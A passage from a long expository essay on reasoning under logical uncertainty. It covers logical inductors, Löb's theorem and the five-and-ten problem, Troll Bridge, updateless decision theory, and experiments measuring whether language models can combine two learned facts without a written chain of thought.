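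*Logical Induction* solves this by requiring traders to be continuous, so that a small change in price changes what a trader buys only slightly. Suppose the only trader buys 0.6 − p shares of A when the price is p dollars, where buying a negative number of shares means selling. It buys at 50 cents and sells at 70 cents, so the program sets the price at 60 cents, where the trader does neither. With many sentences, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees prices at which the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit in any world. The program searches for prices close enough to these that the trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, or at most $1 in total.

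That deals with one trader, but there are infinitely many, so the program combines them into a single large trader. It adds one trader each day from a list of all the efficient traders. It scales down any trade that could take a trader over its budget, and it gives less weight to traders further down the list and to larger budgets, so the combination can never lose more than $2. The combination gets a fixed fraction of each trader's profits, so if any trader on the list could make unlimited profits, the combination would too. But the program's prices keep the combination's profits below $1, so no trader on the list exploits the market.

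### What the criterion guarantees

The price of every sentence eventually settles, because if the price of A kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The final prices also obey the laws of probability. Theorems end up at $1 and sentences that the axioms refute at $0. If A implies B, then B's final price is at least as high as A's. A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute ends up strictly between $0 and $1.

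In the limit, a logical inductor therefore believes every consequence of its axioms, like an agent in the possible-worlds model, but it doesn't reach that state on any particular day. For theorems, this result alone wouldn't be very impressive, because a program could achieve the same by pricing every sentence at $0 until it finds a proof and at $1 afterwards.

A logical inductor does much better than that, because it learns patterns before the proofs arrive. Take a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes far longer to run on each new input. Let Aₙ be the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". We can prove each Aₙ by running the program, but suppose the axioms don't prove the general claim. The sentences are quick to write down, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

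Pₙ(Aₙ) → 1 as n increases,

even if the program won't finish with input n until day 2ⁿ. Otherwise a trader could buy a share whenever the price was below, say, 95 cents, wait for the proof, and gain at least 5 cents. By holding only one unproved share at a time, it could repeat this forever with very little at risk. *Logical Induction* compares the agent to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checks enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the new ones.

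Proof length therefore matters much less here than in models that count steps. The agent can easily come to believe a consequence without deriving it if the consequence belongs to a sequence of theorems that a program can write out quickly.

The agent also learns how sentences are related. The prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" come to total $1, even while the agent can't tell which is true. If exactly three of every seven sentences in some easily written sequence are true, the prices in each group of seven come to total $3. The agent can therefore respect a consequence of its beliefs that concerns a group of sentences before it has settled any of them.

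### A remote digit of pi

Sometimes there is no pattern that an efficient trader could use. One example is a series of sentences of the form "this digit of pi is a 7", where the positions of the digits grow extremely fast. *Logical Induction* uses the Ackermann function to choose the positions. In the function's usual form, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is too large to write out in full. A sentence about a digit that far out is easy to write down, even though calculating the digit is infeasible.

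If no efficient strategy can find a pattern in these digits, the agent's price for the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents. If it stayed at 7 cents, a trader could buy 1,000 shares over time for $70 and expect about 100 of them to pay $1 each. If it stayed at 13 cents, a trader could profit by selling. Once the deductive process settles a particular digit, the price of that sentence goes to $0 or $1. Ten per cent is a reasonable credence for an agent that hasn't calculated the digit, even though the digit isn't random.

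The example works only if the positions are this remote. A program can calculate the nth digit of pi in a time that grows only as a power of n, so it can write down whichever of "the nth digit is a 7" and "the nth digit is not a 7" is true quickly enough for the result about patterns to apply. A logical inductor must therefore eventually know the nth digit on day n, whereas a sensible person who didn't think the calculation was worth the time would stay at 10 per cent.

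### Calibration and trust

A credence of 80 per cent is hard to check for one mathematical sentence, which is either true or false, but its meaning is clearer across many sentences. If a logical inductor assigns a probability of about 80 per cent to infinitely many sentences in an easily generated sequence, and the axioms prove or disprove each of them, then about 80 per cent of them are true in the long run, provided that the proportion converges.

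Without this condition, an agent can price every sentence correctly and still seem badly calibrated. For example, sentences might come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, and so on, where all the sentences in a block are true if a particular remote digit of pi is even and false if it is odd, with a different digit for each block. Before the digit is computed, 50 cents is the right price for each sentence. But after a very large block of true sentences, the agent will seem to have been far too doubtful, and after an even larger block of false ones, far too confident.

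An agent could also appear well calibrated by pricing some sentences it is certain are true at 80 cents, which raises the share of its 80-cent sentences that are true. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove the stronger result that, when the proportions converge, no efficient method can pick out a series of sentences on which a logical inductor's prices are too high or too low on average.

A logical inductor also comes to trust its later credences, in that its current credence in a sentence approaches the average credence it expects to have on some later day. The agent in the school meets this condition when it divides by 2. Half of the nearby numbers are even, so there is a 50 per cent chance that its credence in "6,299 is prime" will drop from 11.4 per cent to zero, and a 50 per cent chance that it will double to about 22.9 per cent. The average is still 11.4 per cent. If the agent expected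 the division to raise its credence on average, it should have raised it already. An agent that can predict its later credences can also estimate whether further thought is likely to change its decision.

If a logical inductor supposes that it will later give a sentence a credence of at least 95 per cent, it gives that sentence roughly 95 per cent or more now. Sentences about its own prices are a reasonable exception. Let the sentence L be "the price of L on day n is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, L is true and the price is too low; otherwise, L is false and the price is too high. A logical inductor's prices for such sentences approach 50 cents so closely that no efficient trader can predict whether they will be below 50 cents. This is possible because traders' buying and selling must vary continuously with the price. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling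 at 50 cents would trade at every price.

### The school on sports day

These results all describe what happens as the days go on without end, so we can't use them to work out what a logical inductor would believe about 6,299 on sports day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we replace its prices on any finite number of days with nonsense. It could therefore price "6,299 is prime" at $0 today and for the next million days, or price both that sentence and its negation at $1.

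There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could work out, for any sentence and any distance, the day by which the sentence's price would be within that distance of $1 if it were a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence was a theorem by searching at the same time for a proof and for a day on which the price was too low for a theorem. One of the searches would always succeed, but no program can decide which sentences are theorems of arithmetic.

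The theory also defines efficiency very loosely. By its standard, trial division is fast enough to settle "n is prime" on day n, so a logical inductor eventually prices that sentence near $0 or $1 on that day, instead of at the proportion of nearby numbers that are prime. This standard doesn't distinguish between five divisions and 22, the difference that mattered to the planner. *Logical Induction* allows for stricter definitions, such as a limit of n² steps, which would make logical inductors faster but less capable, and would still provide no guarantee for a particular afternoon.

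The known algorithm is also far too slow to run. Each day it searches through possible lists of prices and checks each list against every way of making the sentences in the trades true or false. With 100 sentences, there are more than 10³⁰ ways. *Logical Induction* describes the running time as "abysmal" and doesn't propose the algorithm for practical use. It compares the algorithm to Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction. No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method, but it resembles practical methods that combine many predictors and give more weight to the accurate ones.

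Even with a fast enough computer, the agent in the school would have another problem. The algorithm assigns probabilities to more and more sentences as the days pass, but it has no way to prioritize the question the planner needs answered.

The agent is probably right to start at 11.4 per cent and move to 55 per cent after five divisions. Logical induction supports the general approach of using the frequency among similar cases until something better is available, and keeping the credences of related sentences consistent. It gives more guidance about where credences should start than Skipper and Bjerring's model does. But the case for those particular figures comes from number theory, and the logical induction criterion would allow very different ones at the time.

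### Two research agendas from 2026

Two research agendas proposed in 2026 use logical inductors to study what agents are, which makes the slow algorithm less of an obstacle.

One research agenda aims to explain actions and goals in terms of beliefs. It starts from Garrabrant and colleagues' proof that a logical inductor learns to predict its own prices. Suppose we connect a logical inductor to a machine that rings a bell whenever the price of "the bell will ring" is high. The inductor should learn that this sentence comes true when the inductor believes it. In this agenda, beliefs of this kind count as actions, and certain likely statements that depend on them count as goals. Game theorists usually specify the players' actions and payoffs in advance, but the hope here is to derive both from the players' beliefs.

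So far only the starting point has been proved. The proposed definition of an action also covers many things that nobody would call actions. And if choosing consists in being unsure what one will believe next, a logical inductor would have less and less to choose, because its beliefs settle over time.

The other agenda is about the order in which the algorithm lists its traders. Any order satisfies the criterion, but traders near the top influence the early prices more. Two logical inductors with the same theorems could therefore disagree for a very long time. In this agenda, the order serves as a simple model of an agent's biases, and perhaps of its preferences.

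A person's biases also save effort, because they determine which ideas the person never considers, but the algorithm's ordering of traders saves none. Unlimited profits are still unlimited when multiplied by a tiny weight, so the algorithm eventually has to run every trader. One suggestion is to protect the agent only against traders with short descriptions. It is still unknown which theorems would hold after that change, and whether the new algorithm would be fast enough to use.

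## Choosing an act before its consequences are derived

The planner at the school can wait for a credence about 6,299 before deciding about the bibs, because the factors of 6,299 don't depend on what the planner orders. But when an agent knows its own program, its choice is one of the consequences it hasn't derived yet, because its program and situation together determine what it will do, and it can choose badly if it derives its choice too soon.

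*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with the *five-and-ten problem*. An agent that cares only about how much money it gets can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own program and the rules of the situation, and it chooses by searching for proofs. If it can prove that taking the $5 leads to one payoff, that taking the $10 leads to another, and that the first payoff is higher, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though $5 is less than $10.

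### Löb's theorem

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let P be any sentence, and suppose that a system of logic, such as Peano arithmetic, can prove

if P is provable, then P.

According to Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that P is true whenever the system can prove P, then it can prove P itself. A system can therefore prove this premise only about sentences that it can also prove outright. This is surprising because the premise looks so weak that one might expect a reliable system to be able to prove it about every sentence.

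The proof uses a self-referential sentence S, "if S is provable, then P". Suppose S is provable. The system can then also prove that S is provable, since it can check the proof. From these two facts it can prove P. By the premise, if P is provable, then P, so P holds. Thus if S is provable, then P, which is S itself. So S is provable, and the system can therefore prove P.

In the five-and-ten problem, let P be "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0".

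1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent searches for long enough to find the proof.
3. P gives the $5 a higher payoff than the $10, so the agent takes the $5.
4. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
5. It doesn't take the $10. In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" is true. This is where the untaken act makes a conditional *vacuously* true. The sentence would be just as true with a million dollars in place of $0.
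6. Both halves of P are true. So if P is provable, then P.
7. The agent's logic can prove this from the agent's program, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P.
8. The agent finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*, although every step is valid and P is true. The agent goes wrong by treating "if I take the $10, I get $0" as information about what *would* happen if it took the $10.

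Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, traces the problem to the comparison between acts. An agent that takes any act it can prove to be worth at least $7 will safely take the $10, because it relies only on a conditional about the act it actually takes, which can't be vacuous. But an agent that has the $10 as its fallback and looks for something provably better can prove that the fallback yields $1 and switch to the $5.

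### Deriving the choice last

In the possible-worlds model, an agent that knows its program and its situation already knows what it will do. It takes the same act in every world it considers possible, so it has no alternative to compare that act with. If it tries to calculate the average payoff in the worlds where it acts differently, it has to divide by their total probability, which is zero.

An agent with limited time seems better off because, until it has derived its own choice, both acts are still open and it can work out what follows from each. It should derive the payoffs first and its choice last. The spurious proof reverses this order by introducing the agent's choice of the $5 at step 3 and deriving the payoff of the $10 from that choice at step 5.

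However, an agent that looks at short proofs first, which is normally a sensible way to save time, may find a spurious proof before an ordinary one. Vladimir Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes a situation in which the better payoff arrives only after a long calculation. An ordinary proof of that payoff has to follow the whole calculation, but the spurious proof can skip it because it doesn't depend on what really happens after the untaken act. Löb's theorem also remains relevant when proof length is limited, since Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version for reasoners with limited memory and speed.

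An agent can also be misled by what it knows about the order of its own proof search. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies agents that use the first payoff they can prove for each act. The spurious argument works on such an agent only if the agent knows that it would find a proof of "$10 leads to $0" before the ordinary proof of "$10 leads to $10".

### Acting against any proof about oneself

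One remedy is to keep the agent from ever proving what it will do. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev presents a rule that he and Vladimir Nesov developed and call "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether its logic proves that it won't take some act. If so, it immediately takes that act.

Suppose the logic proved that taking the $10 leads to $0. It also proves from the rules of the situation that taking the $10 leads to $10. The two payoffs conflict, so the logic proves that the agent doesn't take the $10. The chicken rule then makes the agent take it, and the logic has proved something false. If the logic proves only truths, this can't happen. The agent therefore finds only the correct payoffs, takes the $10, and never has to apply the chicken rule.

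But the agent must be able to tell whether a proof of any length exists, and no program can always do that. Slepnev gives the agent an imaginary device, called an oracle, that answers such questions.

Benson-Tilsen also gives his agents an oracle, and shows that some form of this trick is unavoidable for them. To guarantee the best result, an agent must first check every act for a proof that it leads to the highest possible payoff. If the agent could prove that it won't take the $10, it could also prove, vacuously, that taking the $10 leads to that payoff, so it would take the $10, just as it would under the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen is uneasy about this because the agent seems to undermine its own self-knowledge, and might delete the rule if it could edit its program.

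### Credences and random exploration

Agents could also use credences instead of proofs, which helps with a related difficulty. An agent that has to *prove* that its later self will act well runs into Löb's theorem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) cites Stuart Armstrong's observation that agents who reason with probabilities don't face this obstacle.

In the five-and-ten problem, credences can go wrong just as proofs do. Suppose an agent chooses between $5 and $10 every day using a logical inductor, whose credences are prices in a market. A wealthy trader keeps betting that the $10 would be worth nothing, and these bets are void unless the agent takes the $10. The agent trusts the prices and takes the $5, so the trader never loses money and the agent can keep taking the $5 forever.

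Making an agent slightly uncertain about its own act doesn't fix its reasoning. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent expects going right to be a disaster, because it would be insane if it did so. That prediction may be correct for the cosmic ray case, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to avoid the right path.

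The agent could instead try each act at random now and then. Taking the $10 occasionally would settle the trader's bets and ruin the trader. If the agent explores in one choice out of a hundred by picking a bill at random, it loses only 2.5 cents per choice on average. But exploring that often is far too dangerous if one of the acts is driving off a cliff. The agent must also be unable to predict when it will explore, or it may treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

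An agent can draw the wrong conclusion even from unpredictable exploration. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an applicant for a security guard job is interviewed by an excellent judge of character. The interviewer can't foresee a theft that happens at random, so an applicant who explores may find that stealing is profitable. But an applicant with a settled policy of stealing would not get the job.

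### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents a problem, based on results by Sam Eisenstat, that defeats all of these remedies. An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10, not crossing 0, and being on the bridge when it blows up −10. A troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for a dumb reason.

Suppose the agent's credences respect logic, so that it is certain of whatever is provable. It also has a chicken rule, which makes it cross if its credence that it will cross is 0. Otherwise it chooses the act with the higher expected value, and stays if there is a tie. The troll counts crossing because of the chicken rule as dumb. Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up".

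1. Suppose B is provable. The agent is then certain that crossing is worth −10.
2. Suppose it crosses anyway. Staying is worth 0, so the agent isn't crossing for the payoff, and the chicken rule must be the reason.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge.
4. So if B is provable, then B. By Löb's theorem, B is provable.

The agent is therefore certain that the bridge would blow up, so it doesn't cross. That might be reasonable for an agent that could act only on proofs, since it can't prove that its own logic is consistent. But this agent is supposed to weigh risks. If it were 99 per cent sure of crossing for a good reason, crossing should be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. The proof doesn't depend on the size of the loss, so the agent would still refuse if the explosion meant losing only a millionth of a unit, even though crossing would then be worthwhile at any chance of safety above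 about one in ten million.

Random exploration doesn't help if the troll also counts it as a dumb reason to cross. Demski reports, without giving the proof, that a logical inductor that explores may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing. A simple learning program that does no logical reasoning and starts out optimistic about the bridge keeps crossing.

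One reader replied that the agent's reasoning is sane, since an agent that proved it was safe to cross would have proved its own consistency, and only an inconsistent logic can do that. Demski answers by analogy that a chess player working out what a move leads to shouldn't start by assuming that only a bad player would make it. That would again put the judgement about the agent before the comparison of consequences. The player might then avoid the move only because it looks insane, even if it looks that way only because the player avoids it.

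The reply has some force for an agent that acts only on proofs, but very little for one that is meant to take calculated risks. Dropping the chicken rule isn't an easy fix, because the much more common spurious proofs would return. Demski argues in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) that an agent is open to a Dutch book unless it values each act by what it expects *given* that it takes the act. He acknowledges that Troll Bridge is a serious problem for that view.

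### Learning which promises to trust

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that faces a long series of decisions. Each time, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then sees the reward it gets. The theory avoids the question of what reward an untaken option would have given. The agent also has a list of *hypotheses*, which are programs that output a recommended option and a promised reward for it.

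A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions. Its estimates must not be higher than its actual rewards on average in the long run. And if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have grounds for rejecting it. It gets these by following the hypothesis's recommendations in some rounds and adding up

reward − promise.

This total has to fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis. For example, a hypothesis that promises 0.8 and delivers 0.5 on average has a total of about −30 after 100 tests.

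One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction before each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, or all its wealth if it has less. The agent takes the act that the highest bidder recommends, and that hypothesis pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses also receive small allowances, so those that run out of wealth can bid again.

In the five-and-ten problem, let the $10 count as a reward of 1 and the $5 as 0.5. Whenever the agent tests the hypothesis "take the $10 and get 1", it gets the promised reward, so the hypothesis's total stays at 0 and the agent can't go on rejecting it. From some round on, the agent must then estimate a reward of 1. Since it isn't allowed to overestimate, it must get 1 on average, which means taking the $10 almost always. This improves on the market with the wealthy trader, because a hypothesis that is pessimistic about the $10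 can do no harm here. It can only recommend something else and promise a reward for that.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the agent can efficiently identify an option that guarantees some reward in each round, its long-run average reward will be at least the average guaranteed amount. The same holds for options whose rewards only look random to the agent. Suppose the agent can choose between a fixed payment and a payment equal to a remote binary digit of pi. If it can't predict the digits, it learns to choose the digit when the fixed payment is below 0.5 and the fixed payment when it is above 0.5.

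The theory also covers a choice that a logically omniscient agent cannot make consistently. The first option gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives a reward of 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew which option it would choose would prefer the other. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to choose the first option.

When two such agents play a game against each other, they can settle on almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. This includes cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but the agents may settle on something worse.

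All these guarantees concern long-run averages. In one sample scheme, the i-th hypothesis on the list gets an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. Suppose the first hypothesis recommends the $5, the tenth recommends the $10, and no others bid. The tenth needs more than 0.5 to win an auction, so it has to save its allowance for about 3 × 10²¹ rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that no theory of this kind can determine what odds an agent should accept on a single unproved conjecture today.

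### Putting a stand-in in the agent's place

People can easily think about acts they are sure they won't take. Cooks know what would happen if they put a hand on a hot stove, which is why they don't. A 2026 proposal starts from this observation and suggests that an agent simulate its own possible acts as if they were somebody else's, with the methods it uses to predict other agents.

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent can evaluate taking the $10 by imagining a different program in its place that takes the $10, and working out that this program gets $10. The conclusion isn't vacuous, because the program does take the $10. Benson-Tilsen notes that substituting other programs gives correct answers when the payoff depends only on the act. But if the substitute is an exact copy of the agent, the agent may be able to prove what the copy does, and the spurious proof can return.

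It's also unclear how much of the world to replace along with the agent. Suppose two copies of an agent must each decide whether to give up $5 so that the other gets $10. They run the same program, so either both give and each gains $5, or both keep their money and gain nothing. If each agent imagines a stand-in for itself alone, it will treat the other copy's choice as fixed and conclude that keeping the $5 is better whatever the other does, so both will keep their money. Troll Bridge is also a problem, because the troll reacts to the agent's reasons, and a stand-in that simply crosses has no reasons.

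Demski and Garrabrant had already pointed out that anyone who can put a different agent into a situation has divided the world into the agent and everything else, "which is most of the work". The proposal's author admits that someone still needs to explain how agents come to think of something as external. Until then, the proposal is a good description of what people do, but it doesn't give an engineer a procedure.

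### Paying because of a digit of pi

In the cases so far, the agent has to compare payoffs before it derives its choice. In *counterfactual mugging*, it may regret deriving a fact that has nothing to do with its choice. The following version is from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, with odd and even swapped. Omega, a completely reliable predictor, computes a remote digit of pi. If the digit is odd, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is even, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid had the digit been odd.

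Before anyone has computed the digit, the agent's credence that it is even is 0.5. Agreeing to pay is therefore worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and refusing is worth nothing. Agreeing would be worthwhile even if the chance of an even digit were only 1 per cent. Now suppose the agent learns that the digit is odd, and Omega asks for the $100. Paying brings it nothing in return. Watson gained by looking at Moriarty's note, but an agent that computes the digit before choosing its policy may talk itself out of a very good bet.

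*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* defends paying by imagining that the agent, which can't compute the digit, has to write a successor program that will be able to. Deciding whether the successor should pay amounts to deciding whether to bet on the digit, and an agent willing to bet on digits of pi should accept. If the agent would refuse to pay once it knew the digit, it would want to replace itself with a program that pays. Updateless decision theory (UDT) avoids this conflict by having the agent follow the policy that looked best from its earlier standpoint.

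The case against paying begins with Omega's prediction. If the digit is even, Omega has to work out what the agent would do in the impossible case where it is odd. Nesov suggested that Omega could edit the agent's program so that the part that computes the digit returns "odd", and then see whether the program pays. Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, objected that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if an even digit were odd, so the result depends on how Omega makes the edit. The question is clearer if Omega predicts what the agent would do if someone *told* it that the digit was odd. Dai also suggested a reason to pay in Nesov's version. The agent can't tell whether it is the original or the edited copy, so it should act as if it didn't know the digit.

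Dai also asked whether Nesov would still pay if the digit of pi were replaced by the number 0. Nesov thought the same idea applied in principle, though the edit would be much harder. The objection seems right in this case. An agent may once have had a credence of 0.5 about a remote digit, but it probably never had one about whether 0 is even. It can't return to a standpoint from before it knew any logic, because it needs some logic to compare policies, and a logical inductor's earliest prices may be nonsense.

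An agent that can commit itself to paying before it computes the digit should clearly do so. If it has made no commitment and already knows the digit, the case for paying is only as strong as the case for returning to its earlier credences. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) illustrates the difficulty with a mugger who comes back every week and uses the result of the same coin toss. Judged by the earlier credences, the agent should still pay each time, and after a year it has paid $5,200.

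### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

An earlier standpoint may also leave out a possibility entirely. *Open-minded updatelessness* gives the example of Alice, who is playing Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Her opponent predicts her policy perfectly, so he swerves if she is committed to keep going. It then occurs to her that he might be crazy and keep going whatever she does. She would lose 10 in a crash and 1 by swerving, so she should swerve if the chance that he is crazy is above one in ten.

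An open-minded agent asks what credence it should have given the new possibility at the start, and then follows the policy that would have been best with that credence. Alice may therefore abandon her commitment and swerve. But a sane opponent who foresees this can keep going to make her consider that he might be crazy. If she ignores new possibilities, he can't exploit her this way, but she will crash into an opponent who really is crazy. *Open-minded updatelessness* shows that no policy can always avoid both problems, and favours open-mindedness even though others can sometimes exploit an open-minded agent.

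## What language models can infer without writing out their reasoning

Most of the agents so far were imaginary, so whoever described them chose what they believed and how long each inference took. Researchers can measure these in a language model, a program that has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. They can teach the model two facts, check that it recalls each one, and then ask a question that requires both.

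Suppose a model has learned that Russ is married to Hay and, from a different text, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Researchers call "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" a *two-hop* question, because the model has to recall that Russ's spouse is Hay, whom the question doesn't mention, and then that Hay was born in Showing.

The researchers may let the model write out a chain of thought first, so that it can state that Russ's spouse is Hay and then recall where Hay was born, or they may require it to name the city immediately. The answer follows easily from what the model has stored, so a logically competent agent should be able to give it either way.

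### Why one forward pass has a fixed depth

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, using the lists that the layer below produced for that token and the tokens before it. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it ends with a prediction of the next token.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, point out that a forward pass can take information through only as many sequential steps as the model has layers. A longer question gives each layer more to compute in parallel but adds no layers. To get more steps, the model has to write a token and read it back in. A 200-token chain of thought gives it 200 sequential passes.

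The main test problem is like hearing a list of ways to rearrange five cups and having to work out where the cups end up. If the model writes down the arrangement after every move, each step is easy. Small transformers that learned to do this were right on lists of every length tested, up to 128 moves. When the researchers erased these written steps just before the answer, accuracy fell to chance, which is 1 in 60 because the permitted moves can lead to 60 arrangements. Models trained to answer without writing the steps could handle short lists, and those with more layers could handle longer ones, but all of them failed when the lists became too long for their number of layers.

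He and colleagues also erased the chains that openly available reasoning models wrote for two sets of mathematics problems, which lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling a chain's individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain, but accuracy didn't fall when only the order of its sentences was shuffled.

Depth matters much less for the question about Russ, which needs two lookups. Even a fairly small model may have 32 layers, so if such a model fails, the number of layers is unlikely to be the only reason.

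### Two facts learned separately

Russ and Hay come from an experiment in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024). If the people were real, a model might have read the answer to the whole question somewhere, so the researchers invented 693 married couples and gave one member of each a birthplace. They then fine-tuned (further trained) four models, all now old, on these facts: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o.

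For 450 of the couples, the training data included the two-hop question with its answer, both with and without a chain of thought, so that the models could learn the task. For the other 243, it included only the two separate facts. Each question appeared in 30 wordings so that the models would learn the fact and not just a sentence. The test consisted of two-hop questions about these 243 couples.

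The models recalled the separate facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. There was no sign of partial success either. The two models that the researchers could check gave the correct city about the same probability as a city taken at random from the other answers.

The models may have failed because they stored the facts in the wrong order. If Hay's birthplace is in a lower layer than Russ's marriage, the model has already passed the birthplace by the time it retrieves Hay's name. But if the facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and the models should have answered about half the questions correctly. Balesni and colleagues also trained the marriages into the lower layers of Llama and the birthplaces into the layers above,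 but Llama still failed. A version that they trained to represent the spouse's name internally when it read the question failed too. It learned to do this only for the couples in its training questions.

Llama did better than chance when the two facts about a couple had always appeared in the same training document. This is weak evidence of inference, because a model trained on text that often mentions Russ and Showing together may simply learn to associate them. Llama also did better than chance without any fine-tuning when both facts were in the prompt among facts about ten other couples.

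The best evidence comes from questions that combined an invented fact with a familiar one. For instance, the researchers taught Llama that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, Llama recalled more than 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones. Without a chain of thought, it answered about 20 per cent of the combined questions correctly, which is very roughly three in ten of those for which it could recall both facts. Because the people were invented, the model can't have memorized the answers. A single forward pass can therefore combine two facts the model learned separately, but it does so unreliably.

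### Countries and years

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tested 41 models on facts about the real world. To avoid questions whose answers models had simply picked up, they searched about 4.8 billion documents and dropped every question whose starting point and answer appeared in the same document. The remaining 7,232 questions form a test called SOCRATES. When scoring each model, they also discarded questions it answered correctly even with the crucial name removed, since it might have been guessing. Without these precautions, models scored about three times as high.

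The score is the share of two-hop questions that a model answers correctly when it knows both facts. It depended greatly on the type of intermediate answer linking the two facts. For example, the intermediate answer is a country when the question asks for the national anthem of the country where a certain university is, and a year when it asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born.

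| Model | Country in the middle | Year in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 5.7% |

Without a chain of thought, GPT-4o scored 7.6 per cent overall, mainly because the intermediate fact in 6,975 of the questions was a year. With a chain of thought, it scored 92.8 per cent, and the type of intermediate fact made much less difference.

Both kinds of question require the same inference, from "the F of a is b" and "the G of b is c" to "the G of the F of a is c". If every use of a rule takes the same effort, as in Solaki and colleagues' model, the two kinds should be equally hard. A modeller could assign the rule one level of effort for countries and another for years, but would have to find these levels by testing the language model. Yang and colleagues suspect that texts mention facts about countries together more often, which gives language models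 more training in combining them. They also looked inside a smaller model, Mistral 7B, and found that it represented b, which the question leaves out, more often when b was a country.

### How quickly the difficulty grows

A question can also have three or more hops, such as "Who is the teacher of the adviser of Jennifer's instructor?" In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) invented 500 people and 20 relations between them. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on all the individual facts and a random selection of multi-hop questions, then tested them on questions they had not seen.

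After training on 20,000 two-hop questions, the model answered 99.9 per cent of new two-hop questions correctly, but the same number of three-hop questions left it near chance. It learned three hops with 200,000 questions and four hops with two million. The learning was sudden, as the model still got only 6.3 per cent of the four-hop questions right after training on one million.

Questions with more hops require more training examples mainly because there are more ways to combine the relations. With 20 relations, there are 400 combinations for two hops, 8,000 for three and 160,000 for four. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two places, the model learned four hops from the original 20,000 questions. Teaching it two hops first, then three and then four reduced the increase in training questions needed for four hops from a hundredfold to fivefold.

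The trained model looked up one person after another on the way up through its layers, so longer chains needed more layers. Yao and colleagues prove a lower bound on that number, on the assumption that the starting person doesn't affect which positions in the text the model draws on. For some sets of relations, a model that answers every k-hop question needs at least

k / (8pdH)

layers, where p is the number of bits it uses for each number, d is how many numbers it keeps for each token, and H is how many separate attention units a layer has for fetching information from other positions. The bound grows in proportion to k, but it is far too low to explain the experiments. For the smallest GPT-2, with d = 768, H = 12 and 16-bit numbers, it requires a second layer only when there are more than about 1.2 million hops. The observation that the model works layer by layer is much better evidence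 that a few extra hops take up extra depth.

### Learning a fact in the right role

Yao and colleagues tested their models on people whose facts the models had been trained to combine. For *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) invented 100,000 people, each with a birthday, a university, a closest friend and other attributes. The training texts included ordinary biographies of all of them. For one group, the texts also contained combined statements, such as when a person's closest friend was born, but some people never appeared in such a statement.

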